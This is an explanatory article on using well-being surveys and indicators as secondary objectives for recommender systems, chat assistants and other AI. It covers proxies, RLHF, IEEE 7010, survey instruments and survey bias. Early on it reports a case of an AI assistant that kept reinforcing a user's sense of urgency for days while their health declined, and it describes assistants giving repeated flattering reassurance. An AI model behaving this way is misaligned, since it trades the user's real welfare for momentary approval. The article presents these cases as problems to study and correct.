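# Well-being measures as secondary objectives in AI and autonomous systems

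## What it means to give a system a second goal of well-being

Well-being measures are surveys, scores and statistics that describe how well people's lives are going. Governments collect them to guide policy. Since about 2016, engineers, psychologists and standards bodies have also proposed using them as a secondary objective for artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated systems. The system keeps its main job, such as finding relevant videos or teaching algebra, and its builders add the goal of leaving people better off. Well-being here covers feelings, satisfaction with life, and functioning, which includes health, relationships, purpose and autonomy.

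A system can succeed at its main job while its users end up worse off. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, retell a press account of a person who began a speculative late-night chat with an AI assistant and was still absorbed in it days later. The assistant repeatedly reinforced the person's sense of progress and urgency, while their sleep, eating and grip on ordinary life deteriorated. Each reply, judged on its own, was coherent, agreeable and engaging. One press account cannot establish that the assistant caused the decline, since someone who is already becoming unwell might also talk to a chatbot for days. But scoring each reply on how pleasing it was would not have detected the lost sleep. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies AI's social effects, gives another example in its blog post *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, where scheduling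 software maximises efficiency and leaves workers with erratic hours.

### Objectives, proxies and rewards

Most AI systems work by optimisation. Their builders write an objective function, a calculation that gives each possible outcome a single number, and the system looks for the outcome with the highest number. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, uses "objective function" broadly to include the score in a video game and the penalty for mislabelling a photograph. A large platform may run hundreds of optimising components, each with its own function, though a few high-level goals usually govern the main outputs.

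A system's primary objective is the goal it exists to serve. An auxiliary objective is a second goal that changes what the system does without replacing the primary one. In an invented example, a feed can show a user one of two posts. The user has a 30% chance of clicking on post A and a 25% chance of clicking on post B, so a feed that counts only clicks shows A. The builders then survey users and train a model on the answers to predict how each post affects well-being. It predicts −0.2 for A and +0.1 for B. The builders add half of each post's well-being figure to its click probability. A now scores 0.20 and B scores 0.30, so the feed shows B. Clicks still matter, because when two posts have the same well-being figure, the feed shows the one the user is more likely to click.

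Both inputs in this example are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the builders care about. Clicks stand in for relevance, and predicted survey answers for well-being. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once a system optimises it, and this applies to well-being proxies too.

For systems that learn by trial and error, the objective is a reward, a number the system receives for its behaviour and learns to increase. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, commonly get their reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model to make replies with high predicted approval more likely. Anderson and colleagues argue that this works well when a rater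 can judge success immediately, as with working code or a clear explanation. Their example of failure is a hypothetical user who keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and a rater who sees one exchange at a time won't mark it down.

### Three places where the measure can enter

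A company can act on a well-being measure by writing it into the algorithm's objective, giving it to the product team as a target, or using it to check the finished system. The choice determines who or what responds to the measure, and therefore what can change.

A well-being measure changes training directly only if it is a term in the objective. The training procedure then includes the measure when it calculates the direction of each adjustment to the system, without anyone having to decide to act on it. Such a measure has to meet strict requirements. Partnership on AI lists three: the company can collect data for it, it covers only the people the system affects, and it yields an estimate for outputs the system has not yet produced. Life expectancy fails all three. Even a good satisfaction survey fails the last, because a feed must score thousands of posts before anyone has seen them. The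 objective therefore nearly always uses a model's prediction of a survey answer or of some behaviour, which is one step further from well-being than the survey itself.

When well-being is a team target, managers judge the product team on a well-being figure as they might judge it on revenue, and the team looks for changes that raise it. The algorithm's training changes only if the team decides to change it, but the team has many more options than the algorithm does. Stray gives the example of a social media team that drops personalised ranking and shows posts in chronological order. A ranking algorithm can only choose among orderings of the available posts. It might produce a chronological order, but it cannot remove itself, add a daily time limit or switch off autoplay. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) make the same point about Netflix in *Positive AI*. Designers who consider only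 the algorithm can change only the likelihood of each recommendation, while a wider view lets them also consider the interface, the figures executives use to decide which shows to buy, and even funding for new film-makers.

A well-being measure can also guide an organisation that has no algorithmic objective. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes My Wellness Check, a survey system that assessed 20,311 students and staff at a university over two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its results informed the decisions of administrators and individual students. A controlled experiment with 1,719 people found that the survey, which the designers had built with the community, predicted better and was more pleasant to answer than other well-being assessments. This is evidence for the questionnaire, but the designers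 say it does not prove that surveying people and acting on the results made anyone's life better.

A well-being check after training changes the system only if someone acts on the result. Assessors measure how people fare with the finished product and report to whoever can delay its release or order a redesign. But a check can also work much like an objective. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the one that scores best on a well-being test, the test has shaped the product even though it played no part in training. Van der Maden and colleagues see this as an opportunity for outsiders, who could publish a well-being benchmark for language models and so give developers a reason to improve their scores, without needing access to the training process. Developers would also have a reason to game the benchmark.

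There is some disagreement about whether the team target would be enough on its own. Changes to the product are quicker to make and easier to govern than changes to training, which could be a reason to leave the model untouched. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for momentary approval will keep working against the product changes made around it, and that later optimisation may gradually undo those changes. Their argument is based on incentives, and no experiment comparing the two approaches supports it. It seems plausible for chat assistants, where the harmful behaviour is in the replies themselves, but it is weaker where the harm comes from autoplay.

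### Why a second goal and not the only one

Even if well-being is what finally matters, there are practical reasons why it is usually made a secondary objective. The first is that some measures of it change too slowly. Life satisfaction barely moves from week to week, as van der Maden and colleagues point out, while a feed updates its rankings continually. An algorithm that had only life satisfaction to go on would wait months for feedback and then could not determine which of thousands of actions had caused the change. In practice it would fall back on momentary pleasure, a measure that can be high during "just one more episode" and doesn't capture the next morning's tiredness.

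People also disagree about what well-being consists of. Hedonic accounts define it in terms of pleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, whereas eudaimonic accounts emphasize meaning, growth and the exercise of one's strengths. Even when people agree on the components, the components can conflict. A social platform that pushes its users to spend more time with friends may support their relationships but reduce their freedom to spend the evening otherwise. A user who has just moved to a new city may welcome that push but resent it a year later.

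Changes in well-being are also hard to attribute to any one product, because each product makes up a small part of a person's life. If a teenager's eating habits change, the cause may be the pictures in an Instagram feed, a breakup or a new fitness programme. Causes also run in both directions. Good sleep, for example, improves mental health, and better mental health improves sleep. Stray notes that Facebook could easily ask its users about their life satisfaction but would struggle to say how much of any change it had caused. If such a score were its only objective, a system would receive reward and punishment mostly for changes it did not cause. A primary objective such as solved exercises or completed tasks provides a dense signal that can be attributed to the system's actions, which a well-being score does not.

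Maximising well-being would be open to a further objection even if well-being could be measured perfectly. In *Positive Alignment*, a paper with contributors from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing but warn against treating well-being as one quantity to maximise. People are supposed to decide for themselves what a good life is, and a system that maximises someone else's answer, even a well-meant one, takes that decision away from them.

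Van der Maden and colleagues take the opposing view. They describe enhancing well-being as the single overarching aim that all of a system's objectives should serve, and they cite the writer Sam Harris, who holds that fairness and transparency matter only because they contribute to well-being. But they also call it "impossible (and ill-advised)" to reduce well-being to a single metric, which brings the two camps closer than they first appear. Someone who considers well-being the ultimate aim can still refuse to make a survey score an optimiser's sole objective, because the score is only a proxy. The two camps still disagree about how much of the primary objective to give up when it conflicts with well-being.

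### "Auxiliary" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers also use the terms "auxiliary tasks" and "auxiliary rewards", usually for additions to training that help a system learn its main task faster. For example, a robot learning to navigate might also practise predicting what its camera will show next. The predictions are useful only because making them helps the robot learn features of its surroundings that matter for navigation.

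Potential-based reward shaping is an especially clear example. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), a guess at how promising it is, and gives the system a bonus of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s′*. The discount factor γ, a number at or just below one, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the potentials of the situations in between cancel out of the discounted total. If the final situation has a potential of zero, the remaining total depends only on the starting situation, which is the same for every policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions). The bonuses therefore give the system more frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues recommend shaping for slow well-being outcomes, but add that someone must still specify the long-term goal beforehand.

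Builders add a well-being objective, by contrast, to change which behaviour ranks highest, as when post B came out on top in the invented feed. If the best policy is the same with and without the objective, it is only a training aid, and users will eventually get the same system they would have got without it.

### How the idea developed

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, gave the idea its first large platform. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* (versions dated 2016, 2017 and 2019) holds that autonomous systems should benefit people and the environment "beyond simply reaching functional goals". In 2020 a working group turned this concern into IEEE 7010, a procedure for assessing how a system affects human well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to that group, explain in *IEEE 7010* that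 IEEE issued the procedure as a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a full standard, because the field still knew so little about the effects of AI on well-being. They had no examples of its use to report. In terms of the three places, IEEE 7010 is a check whose results feed back to the team, rather than a term in an objective function.

Later the same year, Stray argued that companies should optimise for well-being measures as well as assess against them. Facebook and YouTube had already added survey-based goals of roughly this kind to their recommendation systems. The IEEE work continues through the IEEE Standards Association's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, which plans guides and further standards. By 2026, researchers had extended the idea to language models. Anderson and colleagues called for an opt-in assistant mode trained for long-term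 well-being, and Laukkonen and colleagues called for making flourishing a technical target alongside safety.

### Stray's four steps

Stray also set out the job as a process, and it remains a convenient outline of the work:

1. Identify the affected community and involve it. The community may include people who never use the product, such as the residents of a quiet street that a navigation app has filled with cars.
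2. Choose a metric. Established well-being indicators are the natural place to start, but many cost too much to collect at scale or do not fit the product, and then the company needs a narrower proxy. Stray suspects that community involvement matters most at this step, because the metric defines the problem.
3. Use the metric in management, in the algorithm, or in both.
4. Evaluate what happened to people, and adapt. The metric itself may need replacing, because people learn to game it or because the world changes, as it did when the pandemic broke many existing machine-learning models.

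Stray asks for transparency throughout, so that the community can take part and hold the company to account.

Some of the steps are better supported than others. Stray worked largely from the Facebook and YouTube cases, which he reconstructed from public statements, interviews and financial reports. Both companies chose a metric and optimised for it, so large firms have carried out those steps. Stray found no record that either company had consulted the people it meant to help, and no public evaluation of whether they were better off. For community involvement, he drew on research into participatory design, which mostly concerns far smaller groups. Partnership on AI concedes that nobody quite knows how a platform would ask a billion users what it should optimise for.

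## Deciding whose well-being counts and how to measure it

Before builders can make well-being an objective of a system, they have to decide whose well-being to count. A system can change the lives of people who never use it, although users are easier to survey because the company can question them on screen. IEEE 7010, as Schiff and colleagues describe it, defines a stakeholder as any person or group that a system affects or might affect. For school software, stakeholders include teachers, parents and administrators as well as students.

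The group whose well-being counts can be wider still. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which advises national statistics offices, separates well-being "here and now" from well-being "elsewhere" (in other countries) and "later" (in future generations), according to IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP*. Measurement gets harder as the group widens. A company can match a user's answers to what that user did in the product. Non-users have no account, so someone has to find them, ask for their consent and survey them separately. Future generations can't be surveyed at all, and even for a whole town the company may have to rely on public statistics, which arrive late and are affected by many things besides its product.

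### How an average hides harm

Suppose a navigation app has 10,000 drivers, and a new routing method saves them time and raises their average well-being by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It also sends traffic down a quiet street, where 200 residents each lose one point. A company that surveys only drivers will see a gain of 0.05. If it includes the residents, the drivers' total gain of 500 points still exceeds the residents' loss of 200, and the average across all 10,200 people rises by about 0.03. To reveal the harm, the company would have to report the residents' figure separately as well as count them in the average.

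The same can happen among users, where a small gain for most can outweigh a large loss for a few. The remedy is to break the results down by group, but this requires knowing which groups to look for. Age and country are easy because the company already stores them. It doesn't record who lives on a street that drivers use as a shortcut, and probably only someone who has talked to those residents will think to check how they are affected.

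Talking to people can change the measure as well as the list of groups. The residents may care most about whether they can sleep with the window open or let their children play outside, and a general question about life satisfaction would not isolate either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) recommends involving different demographic and cultural groups because they can value the same thing differently. Household spending, for instance, captures what matters to some groups better than what matters to others. The results of My Wellness Check suggest that involving people may also improve the questionnaire.

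Involving the people affected has drawbacks. Those who come to meetings may not resemble those who stay at home, and participants may want incompatible things. Results from a questionnaire written for one neighbourhood also can't be compared with national figures. IEEE 7010 allows organisations to adapt established indicators but encourages them to stay close to the validated versions, which seems a sensible compromise.

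### Four accounts of a good life

Choosing a measure also means taking a position on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. It treats perfectionism, the view that things are good for people because they develop human nature, as one way to explain what belongs on an objective list. Builders who accepted different theories would measure different things about a woman who lets an AI assistant write all her letters.

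Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought the value of an experience depended mainly on how long it lasted and how intense it was. A hedonist builder would therefore ask the woman how she felt at many moments, while using the assistant and afterwards, and add up the answers. The U-index, an existing measure of this kind, records how much time people spend in an unpleasant state. Gabriel and colleagues explain that it is based on the idea that most practical interventions reduce suffering rather than maximise happiness.

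The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know they weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel. A builder who measured only mood could not tell a real friendship from a convincing imitation. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they pursue things other than pleasure, so the intuition against the machine may be useful without being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to dismiss hedonism because of this one thought experiment.

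According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this view partly because they could infer desires from choices, whereas they couldn't observe pleasure directly. A feed that counts clicks relies on a similar inference from what people choose to what they want. But Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure and creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Someone with a free and endless supply satisfies that desire every day, yet it is hard to believe that they are better off for it. If well-being were the number of desires satisfied, an app that people use compulsively would also score very well.

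Desire theorists have two ways to repair this. They can give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. A builder would then ask the woman what she wants from the assistant over the coming year and later check whether she got it. Or they can count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This is meant to address cases like that of a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. Users who have seen only one version of a product are in a similar position. A builder could let them use two versions for a month each before asking which they prefer.

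Even fully informed preferences don't always settle what is best for a person. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be the best life for her.

Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A builder would measure each item on the list separately, and might find that the woman's letters had brought her closer to her friends but that she was learning less. Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and critics call such theories élitist. One response is a hybrid theory, under which the listed goods benefit people only if those people also enjoy or want them. A builder could apply this theory by recording how much time a person spends with friends and whether that person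 is glad of it.

A perfectionist builder would test whether the woman can still write a good letter with the assistant switched off, since the quality of her assisted letters mostly reflects the assistant. Neither a mood survey nor a satisfaction question would detect a decline in her skill if she didn't notice it or didn't mind.

Developers can start building before deciding which theory of well-being is correct. The theories often agree about which things are good and disagree about why, so a change that improves mood, progress toward goals, friendships and skills together counts as an improvement under any of them. In harder cases, some measures improve while others worsen, and the choice of theory decides whether the change is an improvement. Gabriel and colleagues therefore want developers to state openly which conception of well-being they have used. When a system may override a user's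 request is a separate question about paternalism.

### The survey instruments

Well-being can't be observed, so every measure of it is a proxy. A proxy has high construct validity when it relates closely to what it stands for. Gabriel and colleagues point out that the measures that are easiest to collect often have low construct validity. Income is easy to record but often doesn't translate into life satisfaction. Health is also a weaker proxy than one might expect. They cite a study of people towards the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being.

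The simplest measure is one question about life as a whole, with answers from 0 to 10. In the Cantril ladder, 0 is the worst possible life and 10 the best. Another common wording runs from "not at all satisfied" to "completely satisfied". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for such questions and reports that close to 90% of its members collect life-satisfaction data. A company that uses the same wording can therefore compare its users with the general population. Mahoney, in *Subjective well-being measurement*, found that countries have settled on a standard measure of life satisfaction but still differ in how they measure feelings and eudaimonic well-being. However, a single question can't show which part of life got worse when an answer drops from 7 to 6.

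The Satisfaction With Life Scale, by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, has five statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. The total is more stable than a single answer because a mistake on one statement matters less. But two of the statements are about the respondent's whole past, covering whether they have got the important things they want and whether they would change anything if they could live their life over. An app can do little to change those answers, so the scale is useful for describing a product's users but not very useful for judging a recent update.

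Unlike those two instruments, the PERMA-Profiler measures the parts of a good life separately. Its name comes from psychologist Martin Seligman's five components of flourishing: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)* describes it as 23 questions that also cover negative emotion, physical health and overall well-being. Respondents answer on scales from 0 to 10. It is the natural choice for a builder who holds an objective list theory, and it can show that accomplishment rose while relationships suffered. Averaging everything into one score would lose that information. Twenty-three questions is a lot for someone who opened an app to check a bus time, and those who finish may not be typical users.

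WHO-5, the World Health Organization's five-item index, covers the past two weeks. Respondents rate how often they felt cheerful and in good spirits, felt calm and relaxed, felt active and vigorous, woke up fresh and rested, and had a daily life filled with things that interested them. Each answer runs from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and the total is multiplied by four to give a score between 0 and 100. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a report on a randomised trial, treats a score below 50 as indicating poor emotional well-being and a change of 10 points as clinically relevant. Ten points equals two and a half steps on the original answers, or about one step up on two or three of the five statements.

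Doctors also use WHO-5 to screen for depression. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* gives its sensitivity as 93% and its specificity as 83%, which means that it flags 93% of people with depression and clears 83% of those without. A company should be careful with these figures, because most of the people the index flags may not have depression. If 100 of its 1,000 users were depressed, for example, the index would flag 93 of them and 153 of the other 900. The licence on the edition from WHO (2024) allows copying and adaptation for non-commercial purposes, so a company should also check the terms before putting the questions in a paid product.

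Repeated short mood surveys register changes in well-being the fastest. In this method, called ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts people at several points in the day or week to report how they feel at that moment. This avoids relying on their memory of how they felt, which can be wrong. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being*, a set of guidelines for AI that responds to people's emotions, advises measuring mood in the days or weeks after someone uses a product where possible, because the immediate effect can differ from the later one. It also warns against treating every negative feeling as a failure, since people choose to watch horror films. The main drawbacks of these surveys are the repeated interruptions and missing answers, since people may well ignore a prompt when they are having a terrible day.

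The OECD Better Life Index compares well-being across countries. It is part of an initiative that the OECD launched in 2011 to measure progress in eleven domains, including jobs, health, housing, civic engagement and the environment. Visitors to the index's website can choose how much weight each domain gets. No single product will visibly change a country's housing score, so builders can't use the index to judge whether an update helped. Its domains are more useful as a checklist. A team that has thought only about mood might notice from the list that its product affects people's working hours.

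The table below compares the six instruments. The sensitivity entries are judgements based on the content of the questions and the period they cover, not results from a trial that compared all six.

| Instrument | Period it covers | Sensitivity to one product | Burden | Comparability across cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | Life as a whole | Very low | One question | Similar wording in many countries, but people use the scale differently |
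| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Life as a whole, including the past | Very low | Five questions | Needs checking for each language and group |
| PERMA-Profiler | Life in general | Low overall, higher for single components | 23 questions | Needs checking for each language and group |
| WHO-5 | Past two weeks | Moderate | Five questions | Poor among European adolescents, limited among adults |
| Repeated mood surveys | The moment or the day | High, with much random variation | Seconds each time, but it adds up | Words for emotions and norms about reporting them differ |
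| Better Life Index | National conditions, updated slowly | Practically none | None for users | Designed for comparing countries |

### Comparing people in different countries

The entry for WHO-5 comes from *Measurement Invariance of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (Cosma, Költő and colleagues, 2022), which analysed answers from 74,071 adolescents aged 11, 13 and 15 in fifteen countries and regions. It tested whether the index had measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Invariance has degrees. The questions may relate to one another in the same pattern everywhere, and each may be equally closely related to underlying well-being. To compare averages, researchers also need people with the same underlying well-being to give the same answers wherever they live.

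The five questions worked as a single measure in only three countries (Armenia, Kazakhstan and Moldova), partly because answers to "cheerful and in good spirits" and "calm and relaxed" overlapped in a way that general well-being did not explain. When Cosma and colleagues dropped the question about cheerfulness, the remaining four worked much better. This shorter version fully passed the tests for comparing boys with girls and one age group with another. It passed only partly for comparing countries, because the researchers had to let the baseline for two of the four questions differ from country to country. They conclude that the shorter version allows valid comparisons, but this depends on a statistical model that includes those adjustments, which a company would lose if it ranked countries by their raw averages. They also mention an earlier study of European adults in which the full index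 had a consistent structure but country averages were still not strictly comparable.

A company with users in many countries can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing each country's answers with that same country's earlier answers. If Czech teenagers habitually give lower answers than Kazakh ones, the habit largely cancels out when the company looks at how Czech answers changed after an update. This works only if people keep using the scale the same way, which is more plausible over three months than over ten years.

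### Why life satisfaction hardly moves

A hypothetical example shows how little a single product can change life satisfaction. Suppose a video app accounts for 5% of its users' life satisfaction, and a redesign improves that part by one point out of ten, a large improvement. Life satisfaction then rises by 0.05 points. Since people answer in whole numbers, about one user in twenty would answer one point higher and the rest would answer as before. If answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 points, the effect is 0.025 standard deviations, and a bad night's sleep could easily change a person's answer by more.

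Suppose the company also asks users whether they regret the time they spent on the app that day, and the redesign cuts the share who do from 30% to 24%. In the same units, that is about 0.13 SD, five times as large. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the gap applies generally. Regret about an hour on the app depends mostly on that hour, whereas life satisfaction also depends on the user's marriage, job and health.

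Life satisfaction measures how someone's whole life is going, so it shouldn't jump whenever an app moves a button. But this also means that a flat score is weak evidence that a change was harmless. The Hume Initiative suggests asking about life satisfaction occasionally and pairing it with a measure that responds faster, such as present mood.

Narrower measures respond faster because they leave things out. Regret covers only what people notice and mind, and a company could lower it by hiding the clock that shows users how long they have been watching. Progress towards a stated goal fits the desire theory well, but someone can progress towards a goal of working eighty hours a week while their health declines. Loneliness matters on nearly every account of well-being, but a companion chatbot might make a person feel less lonely tonight and also less inclined to call a friend tomorrow. General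 user satisfaction is a still weaker measure. The Hume Initiative gives the example of tobacco, whose users may report being quite satisfied.

Measures of success can also miss the extra work users do to make up for a system's faults. Gabriel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people using deliberately worsened versions of a search system succeeded as often as people using the original, because they had changed the way they searched. A builder looking only at whether users reached their goals would have concluded that the worse versions were just as good.

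Another risk is that improving a narrow measure may not improve well-being, even if the two correlate in a survey. For example, people who regret less of their screen time might be happier, but an interesting job could cause both, in which case reducing regret wouldn't make people happier. Gabriel and colleagues consider this a basic problem for the field because most existing well-being measures rest on correlations, and they think only experiments will establish many of the causal links. Until then, it is safest to use a narrow measure for frequent feedback and a broader one to check that well-being is improving too.

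Builders can supplement surveys with observations such as sleep, injuries and job losses, which don't depend on a person's mood when answering a question. Software can also record laughter or facial expressions without interrupting people. These records aren't necessarily more accurate than survey answers, because their meaning can depend on the setting. The Hume Initiative notes that a triumphant shout means one thing on a football field and another in a comedy club. Observed conditions can also differ from how people feel. IEEE gives the example of a town where crime has fallen but residents feel no safer. The town would need both crime figures and a survey to discover this.

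### The IEEE 7010 procedure

IEEE 7010 turns these choices into a well-being impact assessment with five activities. The navigation app will do as an example again.

The organisation begins with an internal analysis. Its staff write down what the system is, what need it meets, who uses it (including people it wasn't meant for), who else it might affect, and how likely various good and bad effects are. For the app, someone should think of the quiet street at this stage. The organisation then holds interviews or focus groups with users and other stakeholders to find out what effects they experience or expect. Schiff and colleagues stress that this goes well beyond ordinary product testing, in which a company mostly learns whether people can use a product.

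Next the organisation builds a dashboard of indicators. IEEE 7010 offers sample indicators in twelve domains, which Schiff and colleagues list as affect (feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. For each indicator, the organisation records its source, its domain, why it was chosen and how it has been adapted. The app's team might reword a sleep question from a national health survey to refer to traffic noise. Adaptation is often necessary because many established indicators describe whole countries, while a product may affect a few hundred people.

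The third activity is data collection. The team plans whom to ask, by what method and how often. It takes a baseline and repeats the measurements after people have lived with the system for a while. It also collects data from a statistically similar population that the system does not affect. In an invented example, residents' average sleep rating falls from 7.0 to 6.4 over a year, while on similar streets without the extra traffic it falls from 7.0 to 6.8. Both kinds of street saw a drop of at least 0.2 points, perhaps because of a hot summer, so the app might explain the remaining 0.4. The streets may also differ in ways nobody measured. Schiff and colleagues concede that tying a change to one product is difficult, but argue that this is a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it.

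Privacy is also harder to protect here, because the residents never agreed to take part and data such as health records, facial expressions and even mouse clicks can be sensitive. IEEE 7010 mentions safeguards such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but it is not a data-protection standard.

In the fourth activity, the team analyses the data and uses the findings to improve the system and how the organisation manages it. In the fifth, iteration, the team revises the dashboard and the data plan, repeats the assessment, and can report the results inside and outside the organisation. IEEE 7010 does not fully specify how an organisation should respond to its findings. The app's makers could stop routing cars down the street at night, compensate the residents, or publish the sleep figures without changing the app.

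The five activities are a procedure for assessment, and a company could carry out all of them without changing what its algorithm maximises. The dashboard holds many indicators, including survey answers from people who have never used the product, and Schiff and colleagues describe no formula for combining them or weighing them against the system's main objective.

It is hard to judge how well the procedure works in practice. Schiff and colleagues had no cases to report in 2020, and the OECD's catalogue entry, *IEEE 7010-2020*, lists no uses either. The catalogue relies on people to submit examples, so there may be uses it doesn't list.

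### Matching measures to systems

The pairings below are starting points to discuss with the people affected. Each combines a measure that can show a change within days or weeks with a broader one that a team would check less often.

| System | People to count | Narrow measure for frequent use | Broader measure to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content feed | Users, with separate figures for groups such as teenagers | Regret about time spent; mood later the same day | Loneliness; life satisfaction |
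| Chat assistant | Users and the people close to them | Progress towards a goal the user has stated; mood in the days after a conversation | WHO-5; time spent with other people |
| Tutoring software | Pupils, teachers and parents | Short questions suited to the pupils' age | A well-being questionnaire validated for that age group |
| Navigation apps, vehicles and delivery robots | Users, pedestrians and residents | Bystanders' reports of stress, noise and feeling safe | Neighbourhood surveys together with injury records |
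| Work-scheduling software | Workers and their households | Sleep; ability to plan the coming week | WHO-5; job satisfaction |
| Mental-health app | Users, including those who stop using it | Repeated short mood surveys | WHO-5; PERMA-Profiler |
| City-wide public service | The whole community, by district and income | Reported problems with the service | The national life-satisfaction question; local data for the Better Life Index domains |

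## Turning slow survey answers into a training signal

To train a system, its builders need a score for each action it takes, but well-being surveys supply far fewer scores. Suppose a video app shows each user 100 videos a day and, after 30 days, asks everyone to rate their satisfaction with the past month from 0 to 10. If 1% of users answer, the company has one rating for every 3,000 videos those users saw, and none for the other 99% of users. The answers also depend on the users' jobs, families and health.

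Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier action caused a later outcome. The simplest approach is to give all 3,000 videos the same score and rely on averages, since good videos should turn up slightly more often in good months. This works in principle but needs an enormous number of answers. Suppose one video raises the monthly answer by 0.001 points and answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. An experiment comparing people who saw the video with people who didn't would need about 64 million answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 1% of users answered, the company would have to survey more than 12 billion people across both groups.

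Anderson and colleagues argue that when feedback is this sparse and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement. Developers therefore need a substitute that is plentiful but still connected to well-being. They can get one in four main ways, and the methods that use people's later outcomes more directly generally require more resources.

### Scoring single replies

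The cheapest method is to score each reply for behaviours that psychologists link to well-being. Developers and psychologists list the behaviours, human raters or a second model check each reply for them, and the score becomes part of the reward. Anderson and colleagues suggest rewarding replies that help users live with uncertainty, invite them to take another person's perspective, and offer emotional support without endorsing their interpretation of events. If a user complains that a friend has stopped answering messages, the reply "she's obviously jealous of you" would score badly. A reply that acknowledges the hurt and asks what else might explain the silence would score well.

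Developers can calculate these scores immediately, without following up with users. The main weakness is that the scores measure the assistant's behaviour, not its effect. People who are good at seeing other perspectives may have higher well-being, but that doesn't mean a chatbot makes anyone better off by inviting them to consider other perspectives. Anderson and colleagues accept that someone would have to validate the behaviours against outcomes that matter. Scoring a single reply also can't show whether a user keeps asking the same question.

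### Predicting survey answers from behaviour

A company can survey a sample of its users, match each answer to the record of what that user did in the product, and train a model to predict the answers from the records. It can then apply the model to all its users, including those it didn't survey. Large content platforms already use models of this kind. For chat assistants, the record is mostly text. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models that estimate a person's score on a psychological questionnaire from their language.

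They warn that such a model may not measure what the questionnaire measures, and regard its estimates as weak, context-specific approximations. For example, a lonely user may never mention loneliness to a chatbot. They also point to a Western bias in this research, so a model might misread people who express distress in other ways.

An even bigger problem is that a model can predict well-being accurately from things that don't cause it. Suppose people who watch videos at three in the morning report lower well-being. The model will learn to predict low well-being from late viewing, and a feed that maximises predicted well-being will try to discourage late viewing. But if insomnia causes both the viewing and the low mood, the users will lie awake without videos and feel no better. A company can reduce this problem by randomly varying what people see and training the model on the resulting differences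 in their answers, but because those differences are small, the company will need far more answers.

### When unhappy users don't answer

A prediction model also inherits any bias in who answers the survey. Suppose a product has 10,000 users, half of them satisfied. Of the satisfied users, 4% answer, which gives 200 positive answers. Only 1% of the dissatisfied users answer, which gives 50 negative ones. The company sees 200 positive answers out of 250, or 80%, when the true figure is 50%. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.)

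If the company knew both response rates, it could correct the bias by weighting each answer by one divided by its group's response rate. Each positive answer would then stand for 25 people and each negative answer for 100. Since 200 × 25 and 50 × 100 both equal 5,000, the weighted result is 50%.

But the company normally can't know these rates. To calculate the response rate of dissatisfied users, it would need to know how many dissatisfied users there are, which is what it ran the survey to find out. It knows only that 2.5% of all users answered. If it assumes that both groups answered at this rate, the weights are equal and the result stays at 80%. But the same 250 answers could have come from a population in which only 20% are satisfied, if 10% of the satisfied users and 0.625% of the dissatisfied users answered. Without some assumption about who answers, the company can conclude only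 that between 2% and 99.5% of its users are satisfied.

Companies know the response rates of groups they can identify from their records, such as daily and occasional users. If daily users are both happier and more likely to answer, using these rates to weight the answers removes the resulting bias. Some bias remains if unhappy daily users answer less often than happy ones. Statisticians call answers "missing at random" if happy and unhappy users with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to respond, but the survey data alone can't show whether this is true.

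A company can estimate how satisfied non-respondents are by picking a small number of them at random and trying much harder to reach them. In the example, 4,800 of the 9,750 non-respondents are satisfied. If the company phoned 200 of them at random and nearly all picked up, about 98 would say they were satisfied. Scaling this result up to all 9,750 and adding the original answers gives an overall estimate very close to 50%.

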